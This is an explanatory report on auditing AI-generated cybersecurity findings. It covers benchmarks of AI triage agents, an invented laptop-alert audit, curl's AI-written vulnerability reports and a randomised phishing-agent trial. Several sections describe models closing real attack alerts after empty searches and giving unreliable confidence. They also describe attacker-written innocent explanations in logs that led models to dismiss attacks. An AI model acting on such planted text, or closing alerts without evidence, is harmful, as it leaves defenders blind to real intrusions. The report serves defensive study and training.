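# Training cybersecurity staff to check AI-generated findings

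## What AI-generated findings are and what auditing one involves

In cybersecurity, an AI-generated finding is any output of a machine-learning system that a security worker has to decide whether to act on. It may be a score that ranks a warning as urgent, a one-word verdict, or a full written investigation with a recommendation. Some findings are wrong, and the organisations that use these systems generally rely on their staff to notice. This is a separate skill from ordinary investigation, though closely related, because the person starts from a finished conclusion instead of raw records. Researchers have mostly studied how analysts behave when an AI system is wrong. Most of the evidence that training can change that behaviour comes from other professions.

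### The security operations centre and its alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and starts the response to attacks. An alert is a message from detection software that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic, endpoint tools monitor individual computers, and a security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs from across the organisation into one searchable place and raises its own alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden attackers and do forensic work.

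Triage means deciding whether an alert is a real threat and what happens to it next. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, partly because people write detection rules broadly so as not to miss anything. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for a rule that fires correctly on activity that is legitimate in that particular environment. The alert alone doesn't show that the activity is legitimate, so somebody has to check the local context. The tier 1 analyst then closes the alert or escalates it. Escalating a false alarm takes up a colleague's time, but closing an alert about a real attack may let the attack continue, because closed alerts may get no further review.

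*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real alert, with identifying details removed, from a university SOC where two of the researchers worked as analysts. A machine inside the network had connected to an outside domain whose name was four common words joined by hyphens, the default pattern for a Cloudflare tunnel. These tunnels make an internal machine reachable from the internet. They have ordinary uses, but at least one known attacker group uses them to control machines it has broken into. The alert's writers said they could not confirm the cause and asked the SOC to find it.

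To settle an alert like this by hand, an analyst looks up the outside address in services that track malicious ones, searches the SIEM for the internal machine involved, checks the network's address records to see which device had that internal address at the time, and then finds the device's owner in a register. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before. The analyst then has to judge what the results mean. Students on this network run their own devices, and it is not unusual for one to set up a tunnel. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts know this but no tool records it. The analyst writes a short closing report, attaches it to the ticket (the case record) and is responsible for the decision, regardless of what software helped to reach it.

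### What staff now receive

The oldest kind of AI help is a score from a classifier trained on past alerts, which estimates how likely a new alert is to matter. The SOC uses the score to sort the queue or to filter alerts out of it. Ndichu and colleagues treat these uses as separate stages, and the difference is large for anyone who has to check the output. A low-ranked alert stays in the queue, but a filter removes an alert before any analyst sees it, so there is no report to check and often no particular reason to look for the alert. A score alone also gives no reasons, so the analyst has little to test except the underlying activity.

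A verdict with a written rationale gives the analyst more to check. Microsoft documents an agent (a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps by itself) that classifies certain alerts, beginning with emails that users report as phishing, as true or false positives. It explains each verdict in ordinary language and shows the steps it took. It resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies an alert as malicious. Staff can change the classification afterwards and give a reason. But this default directs analysts to the alerts the agent classifies as malicious, while any false benign verdicts (real attacks classified as harmless) are among the resolved alerts.

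Summaries condense existing material. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber advances agentic AI for SOC to reduce noise* (2026), a report of a vendor's announcement, lists summaries of serious incidents, reconstructed attack timelines, the affected machines and suggested responses. A summary can mislead even if every sentence is true, because it may leave out a crucial event.

The AI system does the most in investigation reports, where it also chooses which evidence to collect. Banstola and colleagues' tool reads a ticket, runs the chain of lookups described above, in which each query depends on the last result, and drafts a report with an assessment, recommendations and an evidence section. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a design that splits the work among several agents. One manages the process, another matches the alert to a suitable workflow, others gather evidence, and the last reconciles their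 findings and writes a verdict with proposed follow-ups. In both designs, a wrong conclusion can come from a bad inference or from a search the system never ran, and the report reads much the same either way.

A report usually ends with recommended actions, such as isolating a computer, blocking an address or doing nothing. Each action needs its own check, because a report can identify the problem correctly and still recommend the wrong response. For example, disabling an account may be the right response to a stolen password, but it would be a mistake if the account runs the payroll that night.

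### What an audit is, and what it is not

Auditing means checking a single finding against evidence that does not come from the AI's own account, then accepting, correcting or escalating the finding. Outside evidence is essential because the model that produced the verdict also produced the rationale, so reading the rationale closely and judging it plausible is not an audit.

A single report can contain both text that a model wrote and records that the surrounding software captured. In the university SOC, analysts at first distrusted lookup results that the tool presented as text, even when the text was correct. The researchers then had the software capture an image of the page behind each lookup. Banstola and colleagues explain that a text-writing model can make up a sentence about a lookup, but the image came from the surrounding software and showed the source's own page. An analyst can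 use such an image as evidence, although it documents only the lookups the agent selected.

The word "audit" has another use in security. A compliance audit examines whether an organisation follows a law, a standard or its own policy, and it takes months and covers several departments. A compliance auditor might ask whether the SOC reviews its AI findings, but would not normally investigate whether a particular alert came from a real attack.

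Testing a system before buying it is also a different job, because it evaluates the whole system. The benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues is an example. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM, gave each AI system 1,247 alerts one at a time, let it search for evidence, and compared its decisions with answers they had kept hidden. This procedure yields error rates, but it requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case, established independently of the AI system. An analyst on shift has one alert and no answer key, and a system's good average performance is little help in judging that alert.

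Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* distinguishes teams whose staff carry out or pre-approve an agent's actions from teams that let agents act within set boundaries. Pre-approval has some value because a person must agree before the agent acts, but the click records only that agreement, not whether the person checked the logs first. Approval also applies to actions, and a verdict of "harmless" may not propose any. A SOC could require a human click for every blocked address and still let false benign verdicts through unexamined.

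### One audit from start to finish

The following case is invented. At 02:14 on a Tuesday, a laptop in a company's accounts department runs a script that contacts an outside server, and a detection rule fires. By the time the analyst opens the ticket, an AI agent has attached this report:

> The activity is benign. The script is the IT department's inventory job, which runs every night on all laptops. The server belongs to a large cloud provider and has no record of abuse. A search for other suspicious activity on the laptop returned no results. I recommend closing the alert.

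The analyst first splits the text into claims that could each be true or false on their own. This matters more with language models than with older aids. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that the output of a large language model can be partly correct, and a reader who judges the paragraph as a whole will tend to trust the unsound sentences because the others are sound. The analyst then traces each claim to a log or a lookup.

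| Claim in the report | Where the analyst looks | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| The script is the inventory job | The IT department's list of approved jobs, with a digital fingerprint of each file | A job of that name exists, but the file on the laptop has a different fingerprint |
| It runs every night on all laptops | Activity logs of other laptops for the same night | No other laptop ran this file |
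| The server belongs to a cloud provider and has no record of abuse | A reputation service, queried directly | True |
| There was no other suspicious activity | The agent's query, then the same query over a longer period | The agent searched only the ten minutes after the alert; the script file arrived at 01:52 |

The claim about the server is true but hardly matters, because anyone can rent a machine from a cloud provider, and a newly rented one has no history of abuse. The claim about other activity is also true in the narrow sense that the agent searched and found nothing. But an empty result shows only that a particular search found nothing, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. So the analyst has to read the query, including its time window, machine name and the logs it covered, before giving the empty result any weight.

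The analyst next checks which sources the agent did not use. The record of its steps lists the laptop's activity log and the reputation service, but no sign-in records. The analyst opens those records and finds that somebody signed in to the laptop owner's account at 01:47 from an address that had never appeared before. This step is easy to skip because, unlike the others, it doesn't start from a sentence in the report. The analyst has to know what evidence the organisation keeps.

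None of this proves an attack, because the IT department might have updated the script and forgotten to update its list, and the owner might be travelling. The analyst makes two phone calls to check the evidence against local knowledge. Nobody in IT has touched the inventory job for months, and the owner is at home and was asleep at 01:47. If IT had changed the script and the owner had been travelling, the mismatches would have had a harmless explanation and the alert would have been a benign trigger.

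The analyst decides to escalate, which doesn't require certainty. The report's important reasons for closing the alert failed when checked, and closing it would probably have ended all scrutiny. Tsegai and colleagues built a triage system that likewise requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Finally, the analyst records the decision, including which claims failed, which log contradicted them, which source the agent left out, and who answered the phone. The tier 2 colleague can start from that record, and whoever maintains the agent learns that it searches too short a period and ignores sign-ins.

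Fully auditing every report would be self-defeating because, as Banstola and colleagues observe, automation has no point if checking takes longer than working the ticket by hand. An experienced analyst would start with the claim the verdict depends on, here the identity of the script, and might escalate as soon as the fingerprint failed to match. Accepting a benign verdict takes more work than overturning one, because a single failed claim can be enough to reopen the case, but closing it requires the analyst to check that the important claims hold and that no obvious source is missing.

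### Terms for the skill and for its failures

"AI literacy" covers part of what the analyst needed. Much later work starts from the definition in *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which describes it as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Long and Magerko based the definition on a review of 150 documents and had people without technical training in mind. They argue that most users will not need to know how to program AI. One of their competencies is distinguishing problems AI handles well from those that are harder for it, and using that distinction to decide when to rely on human skills. In a SOC, the term has a narrower working meaning, which is the knowledge and skills needed to use an AI system, judge its output and know its limits.

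Those limits are not intuitive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", strong on some difficult tasks and weak on some that look simpler. An impressive analysis of a malicious file is therefore poor evidence that the same agent set the right time window on a search. AI literacy can teach an analyst to expect this, but it does not include knowing that sign-in records exist, where the company keeps them, or whom to call in IT. The audit above needed all three to succeed.

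Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and to discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as isolating a healthy server because a report listed it as infected. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a filter suppresses an alert and nobody looks at the machine. A false benign verdict can fit both definitions. An analyst who reads the laptop report and closes the ticket has followed wrong advice and also missed an attack. It seems most sensible to call the error commission if a person read the verdict and acted on it, and omission if the system closed the alert and no person looked.

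Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues trace these terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation. They also stress that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling. Trust may lead to it, but so may a long queue or the wish to finish a shift, and an analyst who claims to distrust AI can still close tickets based on its output alone. Under-reliance deserves equal attention in training, because an analyst who rejects every finding avoids over-reliance but also discards every correct warning.

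### Lectures, tabletop exercises and cyber ranges

Organisations can teach this in three common formats, each of which covers a different part of the audit. A lecture can explain what automation bias is and why an empty search proves little, but the audience doesn't check anything. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads a team in discussing a scenario, without touching live systems, and introduces new pieces of information, called injects, at planned moments. The team could receive the laptop report as an inject and argue over whether to believe it, whom to call and who has the authority to overrule it. But if somebody proposes rerunning the search over a longer period, the facilitator has to supply the result. A cyber range is a simulated network with working tools, where participants run the query themselves and can get it wrong. It costs more to build and run than a tabletop exercise,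 but it is the only one of the three formats in which participants can carry out the tracing step instead of describing it.

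## How AI findings go wrong in benchmark tests and incident reports

Analysts can check AI-generated findings faster if they know where such findings usually fail. This knowledge comes from benchmarks and from people's accounts of real findings they had to check. Benchmarks measure error rates on artificial workloads. The accounts cover real work, but they rarely include problems that both the AI system and the people missed. Neither source shows whether training helps staff catch the systems' errors, and how people respond to wrong verdicts has to be studied in separate experiments.

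### Closing alerts after empty searches

Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark of 1,247 replayed alerts, in October 2026. They ran the main comparison on an April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the error rates describe an older model. They compared five ways of organising an investigation. In the simplest, the model makes up to three searches and decides in a single pass. In ReAct, each result guides the next search. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own decision. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions to check its draft and answers them before deciding.

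Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The single-pass method, the best of the five, missed 40.4% of these. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

The search records suggest why. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five methods, 211 of the 602 wrong closures followed an investigation that had retrieved nothing. Closing alerts after such investigations also produced 937 correct closures, because most alerts are harmless. Someone who graded only these closures would find about four in five correct and might never notice the problem.

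This is a correlation, and alerts with little surrounding evidence may be harder to judge. But when both the single-pass method and ReAct found records, they made similar decisions, escalating 85 and 79 of the same 120 attack alerts, respectively. ReAct found no records much more often, which helps to explain its worse result. It also averaged fewer productive searches before closing an alert (0.92) than before escalating one (1.24), whereas an analyst would want more evidence before closing an alert.

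### Reviewing the same evidence twice

Self-Refine changed 95 decisions during its review stage, correcting 16 errors and turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. Self-Refine's new errors were mostly false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification mostly closed attack alerts that it had been about to escalate. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had. An analyst who reads that a system double-checked its conclusion should therefore ask what new evidence the second check found.

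Most of the missed attacks were detectable. Of the 225, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods, which all used the same model and search tools. Only three attack alerts had log lines identical to harmless ones elsewhere in the data.

Tsegai and colleagues then redesigned the system as AIDA, which divides the work. One agent plans the searches and writes a verdict that cites the records behind it. Ordinary software runs the searches and keeps a permanent ledger of the results, including searches that found nothing. A second agent sees the verdict and the ledger, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides the case or orders another round of searches. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was sufficiently complete.

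With GPT-4.1 and the same alerts, AIDA reduced the false-negative rate (the share of attack alerts wrongly closed) from 40.4% to 3.1%, missing seven attacks. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, more than any of the five methods, but attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so only about a dozen of the alerts it sent were false alarms.

It is less clear which part of the redesign reduced missed attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the planning agent working alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system. In the main run, the judge overruled the planning agent 31 times, and each time it removed a false alarm. The drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come more from how the planning agent gathered and recorded evidence than from the argument between agents. Results also depended heavily on the choice of model. On the same subset, the open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 in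 this design, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks.

The 3.1% also comes from a narrow sample. Directory listing and WordPress scanning, both ways of probing a website for weaknesses, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for running services and one of the two about an attacker gaining higher privileges, though these numbers are too small to support a rate. In a test on another scenario from the same family of datasets, it missed one attack among 337 alerts. The planning agent had searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. All three agents agreed on the conclusion, but they relied on the same inadequate search, so their agreement did not give an analyst independent confirmation.

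### Removing attacks along with false alarms

A model can receive the relevant evidence and still close the alert. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), Canale simulated a large company's network using Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model received each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events and some background on the people and machines involved.

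In one simulated run, triage by the language model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three. But in 59 of the alerts, the model could see part of an attack. Gemini 4, set to low reasoning effort, closed 21 of these, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31. One attack can raise several alerts, so closing one doesn't necessarily hide the attack. Canale also counted the attacks left with no open alert. Of the 39 attacks the detection software found, Gemini 4 removed 12 from the analysts' view and flash-lite removed 17.

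Invented evidence didn't cause these losses. Every event cited in the answers was in the material the model received, and on real attacks 56–68% of the cited events belonged to the attack itself. A reviewer who checked only that the cited events existed would have passed every citation. To find the errors, the reviewer would have had to check whether the events supported the conclusion.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide too. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, while stating 50% every time would score 0.25. A small model that Canale trained for the task stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number.

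Attackers can also write some of the text that the model reads, since logs record things like file names and the justifications users type in. Canale found that inserted instructions rarely changed a verdict, but plausible innocent explanations did so more often. Within eight attempts, an automated attacker that saw each verdict and could retry got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had not already closed by itself. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four.

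Fixed rules on which alerts the model could close helped. In Canale's recommended design, high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close others only when its stated confidence is high. Over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 attacks whose handling depended on its verdict, but it hid four over three new periods. Canale concludes that the clean result was specific to the first three simulations. The same could be true of any vendor test that reports no missed attacks in a few dozen cases.

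The simulation had unusually complete logs and far more attacks than a real company would face. In the run with 59 attack alerts, more than half of all alerts were genuine. By contrast, Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large environment in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The benchmark figures can show how a system fails, but a SOC can't use them to predict how many attacks its own system will miss or how many of its escalations will be real.

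### Accepting reassuring tool output

AI investigators often work from the output of other security tools, and that output can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with static-analysis tools, which inspect program code for defects without running it. They gave language models functions from real C and C++ projects, some with a vulnerability and some with the vulnerability fixed, along with notes in the style of a static-analysis tool. Some notes were false, claiming either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

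The October 2026 study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors. False assurances lowered vulnerability detection by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 11 points for deepseek-chat, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms didn't significantly lower any configuration's accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked at the flagged line and found the check there.

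Deepseek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers but the false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but hadn't checked for one. Liu and Gao suggest that the model searches for something when a claim says it is missing, but stops searching when a claim says it is present.

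Instructions to be more careful were unreliable. Presenting assurances about the code as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% on one set of vulnerable functions, but on new code the gain shrank to seven points and was no longer statistically significant. It worked better to add a separate step that first checked every claim against the code and then showed the model which ones had failed. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on unseen functions from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false. The gain for another model, qwen-plus, was half as large and could have been chance.

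Kimi K2.6 did not follow the pattern and labelled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and tested single functions in isolation, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold in a SOC. Still, an agent could plausibly treat a clean antivirus scan as it would these notes, so an analyst short of time might do well to check reassuring tool results before alarming ones.

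### Threat intelligence and incident summaries

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure, which analysts use to interpret what they see. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI, Google and Mistral models on 350 threat reports. The models had to extract facts from the reports and generate information about known attacker groups. Earlier claims of success came from tests on texts that can be about 100 times shorter than real reports.

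The models gave inconsistent answers, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Neither adding worked examples to the prompt nor further training solved the problem. The study dates from March 2025, so it doesn't show how often current models make these errors. A reviewer can quickly test for inconsistency by asking a model for the same fact twice. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but matching answers are only weak evidence of accuracy because a model can repeat a mistake.

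In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues worked with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents to examine whether language models could write the final summary of an investigation alone or help an analyst write it. These summaries are intended for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts. Few of them will have followed the investigation, so they would struggle to notice that a summary had left out a crucial event. The analyst who approves the summary may be the last person who can compare it with the case record.

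### The vulnerability reports sent to curl

Curl is a program and code library for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations. Outsiders report suspected vulnerabilities to its maintainers, and Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, has published running accounts of what the security team found when it checked these reports. The accounts cover only one project, but they describe real findings that experts had to judge, and they show how quickly the typical error can change.

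During 2025 and early 2026, many of the vulnerability reports sent to curl were worthless. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg described AI-generated reports with made-up function names and false alarms about common programming functions. Fewer than one report in twenty was valid. The reports were long and elaborate, and maintainers had to verify each claim by hand. LWN, a news site for open-source software, reported that curl had paid up to $10,000 for a critical vulnerability, and Stenberg thought this was why reporters called every vulnerability critical. When curl asked reporters to declare their use of AI, they did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. The project ended the payments on 1 February 2026.

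The reports then improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April almost every report showed signs of AI assistance, yet worthless submissions were no longer a problem. The team confirmed about 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as in 2024. Reporters rarely named their model, so nobody can tie these rates to a particular system. In May, Stenberg said the team was receiving more than one report a day on average, double the 2025 rate, and that most were long and detailed (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The pressure*).

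AI-generated reports have improved, but they haven't become easier to check. A reviewer can quickly expose a made-up function by searching the code for it. The newer reports usually describe code that exists, and often a real defect, so the reviewer has to decide whether an attacker could exploit it.

In May 2026, the curl team received an analysis of its code by Mythos, an Anthropic model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the team spent hours on the five and accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered. According to the analysis, the model had re-checked every candidate against the source code before recording it, but that check couldn't have revealed what the documentation told users to expect.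 The analysis also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with few false alarms among them.

A scan of curl with another AI tool produced 45 findings. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classified 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the remaining finding as completely wrong because the tool had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported 22 issues from an outside engineer who was presumably using OpenAI models, one of which became a confirmed vulnerability.

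These confirmation rates don't measure the models' accuracy. A report that uncovers an ordinary bug is still useful, and earlier tools had already removed many of the easier flaws before the scans. Nobody can count the vulnerabilities a scan missed, because nobody has a complete list of those in curl. Experts' answers can also change. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* describes confirming a vulnerability one Friday and then reclassifying it as an ordinary bug.

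### Failure types and the traces they leave

The cases above suggest the following list for reviewers. One finding can fail in several of these ways at once.

| Failure | Example | What a reviewer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | GPT-4.1 closed attack alerts after searches that returned nothing | Empty results, a narrow time window, or an obvious log that the system never searched |
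| Invented or misattributed evidence | Reports to curl contained made-up function names | A cited item that doesn't exist, or that belongs to another file, machine or case |
| Real evidence, wrong conclusion | Gemini models closed attack alerts without citing any invented event | Citations that all check out but fit an attack as well as they fit the harmless explanation |
| Missing local context | Mythos reported behaviour that curl had already documented | No reference to the owner, the machine's purpose, approved changes or documented behaviour |
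| Right verdict for a wrong reason | GPT-4.1 closed harmless alerts correctly without retrieving any record | A correct outcome with an empty search or an irrelevant event behind it |
| Misplaced confidence | A small model stated 0.9 on every answer | The same number or the same firm wording on easy and difficult cases |
| Text written by an attacker | Plausible innocent explanations led models to close attack alerts | A harmless explanation that appears only in text the suspect could have written |

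Some of these traces are much easier to find than others. One lookup at the original source usually exposes an invented item. Misattribution takes more care to catch because the item is real, as when an AI tool at a university SOC misattributed a malware file's digital fingerprint. Missing evidence, such as the sign-in records in the laptop case, is even harder to notice. Misplaced confidence may leave no trace in a single report, so reviewers have to compare stated confidence with outcomes over many cases.

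A correct verdict reached for the wrong reason is the easiest error to overlook, because nothing bad happens to make anyone reopen the case. A SOC that reviews only its known mistakes will miss these errors, so it also has to check some of its correct closures. An agent that closes a harmless alert after an empty search may close an alert about a real attack in the same way.

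## What analysts do when the AI is wrong in controlled experiments

Testing how people respond to a wrong finding requires showing them one that the researcher knows is wrong. Microsoft did this with professional analysts in a 2025 trial of its phishing agent. When the agent had called an attack harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack far more often than analysts who didn't. Other experiments with security tasks were smaller, recruited students, or measured overall accuracy without deliberately including errors. None of them compared trained staff with untrained staff, so they provide no evidence on whether training changes how people respond.

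### The phishing triage trial

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into giving away a password or opening something harmful. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the Microsoft agent described earlier, which triages suspicious emails that employees report.

The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Of these, 58 had more than three years' experience and 44 had less than one. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. For every email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the text, a list of links, pictures of the pages behind the links, and cleaned copies of any attachments.

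Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict beside each email and could open its explanation. Their queue began with the emails the agent had labeled malicious. The blind group (59) had the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts or explanations and didn't know an agent had sorted the queue.

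The emails came from 93 real reports by Microsoft employees. Experts had judged 11 of the emails malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent its errors. To create a false benign verdict, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to benign and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono also made sure that the explanation didn't obviously contradict the email.

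Every queue contained five malicious verdicts and 20 benign verdicts, and one of each was wrong. Bono told the aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its benign verdicts about 95% correct, which matched the actual rates in the queue. These participants therefore knew roughly how often the agent was wrong, which is more than many analysts know about the systems they use.

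### Missed attacks after a benign verdict

The control group never saw a verdict, so its answers show how analysts judged the same kinds of email without help.

| The agent's verdict | What the percentages count | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Attacks that participants recognised | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Benign, correct | Harmless emails that participants cleared | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
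| Malicious, wrong | Harmless emails that participants called malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Benign, wrong | Attacks that participants missed | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Only the two rows with benign verdicts show a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Control participants missed 17% of the attacks the agent had wrongly labelled benign and 18% of those it had labelled correctly. The mislabelled attacks were therefore no harder to recognise than the others, but the aware group missed 46% of them.

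The agent also made the aware group better at clearing harmless emails. Participants tended to agree with its benign verdicts, which helped on 19 emails in each queue and hurt on one, an attack the agent had mislabelled. An overall accuracy score would mostly reflect the 19, so a SOC that tracked only this score could see it rise while its analysts missed more of the mislabelled attacks.

The pay scheme gave participants a reason to agree with the AI. Bono ranked them on speed and accuracy combined and paid between $35 and $85 for work done in good faith. They earned four points for each attack they recognised and one for each harmless email they cleared. A participant who copied every verdict would have scored 35 of the 40 possible points, against a control group average of about 29 (calculated from the table), and would have finished much sooner. Employers often reward speed too, but they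 seldom pay analysts by rank, so the 46% may not carry over to an ordinary shift.

Bono concludes that participants were not rubber-stamping malicious verdicts. The aware group was not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a false one, and it spent 53% more time on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The trial's table labels these figures as seconds, but they match the reported totals only as minutes.)

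This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Aware participants still accepted more than half of the false malicious verdicts. The control group got 48% of the same emails wrong, so the emails evidently looked suspicious even without any AI. Each person also saw only one of these emails. A simple calculation from the group sizes puts the true difference between 13 points fewer errors in the aware group and 25 points more, so the trial could have failed to detect a sizeable effect. The same calculation for the false benign verdicts gives 12 to 46 points more misses. The ranges overlap, and the trial provides much better evidence that people over-rely on benign verdicts than that they resist malicious ones.

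If the difference is real, one possible reason is that Bono had told participants that benign verdicts were more reliable. Another is that a malicious verdict comes with something to check, such as a suspicious link, while a benign verdict gives the reader nothing in particular to look for. Liu and Gao suggest a similar explanation for why language models disputed false alarms in code far more often than false assurances.

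The order of the queue may also have contributed. For the aware group, the mislabelled attack was always among the last 20 emails, and the other 19 were harmless. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. But Bono published rates for right and wrong verdicts only for the aware and control groups.

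### Closing benign emails without review

Bono recommends keeping the product's default workflow, which he calls "resolve-benign": the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest. In the trial, the aware group judged the whole queue. Bono then estimated the workflow's effect by combining participants' answers on emails the agent had classified as malicious with the agent's verdicts on the others.

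In the trial's headline result, this combination let analysts with the agent find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. That figure holds only if the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails. The gain falls to 3.1 times if a fifth of all emails are malicious, the agent catches only 80% of them, and only 80% of its malicious verdicts are right. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from leaving out the emails the agent judged benign, and 17% came from the participants' use of its verdicts and explanations.

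Bono argues that analysts who review benign verdicts will probably agree with them anyway, so the review takes time and adds little protection. The point about time is strong. In the trial's queue, 20 of 25 emails had a benign verdict. An aware participant spent just under two minutes on each, which adds up to over half an hour on emails that included a single attack. A SOC that receives hundreds of reports a week could probably use that time better.

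The claim that review adds little protection is harder to accept. Aware participants caught 54% of the mislabelled attacks, while analysts would catch none of them under resolve-benign. The aware group did 29 percentage points worse than the control group on false benign verdicts, but only six points worse on false malicious ones. False benign verdicts are also the errors most likely to stay hidden, and the proposed workflow removes the review that could catch them.

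The same result could justify changing the review instead. Control participants caught 83% of these attacks without seeing the agent's verdict. A SOC could therefore sample the emails the agent has closed and ask analysts to judge them before seeing its verdict. This would also produce false alarms, since the control group called about a third of ordinary harmless emails malicious. Bono did not test this approach.

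Bono also reports that the productivity gain did not reduce protection. For an agent that catches 80% of attacks, the estimated share of attacks caught was 70% with the workflow and 79% in the control group. Adjusting for experience reduced the difference to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But each participant saw only five malicious emails, so the trial could easily have missed a real loss of this size. A SOC that uses this workflow also can't catch more attacks than its agent flags, however careful its analysts are.

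The workflow also affects what the SOC can learn from a mistake. When an analyst agrees with a false benign verdict, a colleague can later ask what the analyst checked. But if the agent closes the email by itself, nobody has checked it, and the SOC may discover the error only when the attack does damage.

### What the trial leaves uncertain

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. That is a reason to be cautious about the productivity claims and the recommendation, but less so about the 46% miss rate, which is unfavorable to the product.

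The made-up errors are a bigger problem. Bono created the false benign verdicts from ordinary attacks that the agent had recognised. The agent's real mistakes probably involve unusual or well-disguised emails more often, and analysts would also find those harder without help. The trial therefore doesn't show how many real mistakes a reviewer would catch.

Participants also had to choose between two answers and could not change their choice. They could not escalate an email, ask a colleague or call the supposed sender, as an analyst would in a careful audit. The trial tested whether they would examine the material in the folder instead of relying on the verdict, which is only part of the skill of checking AI findings.

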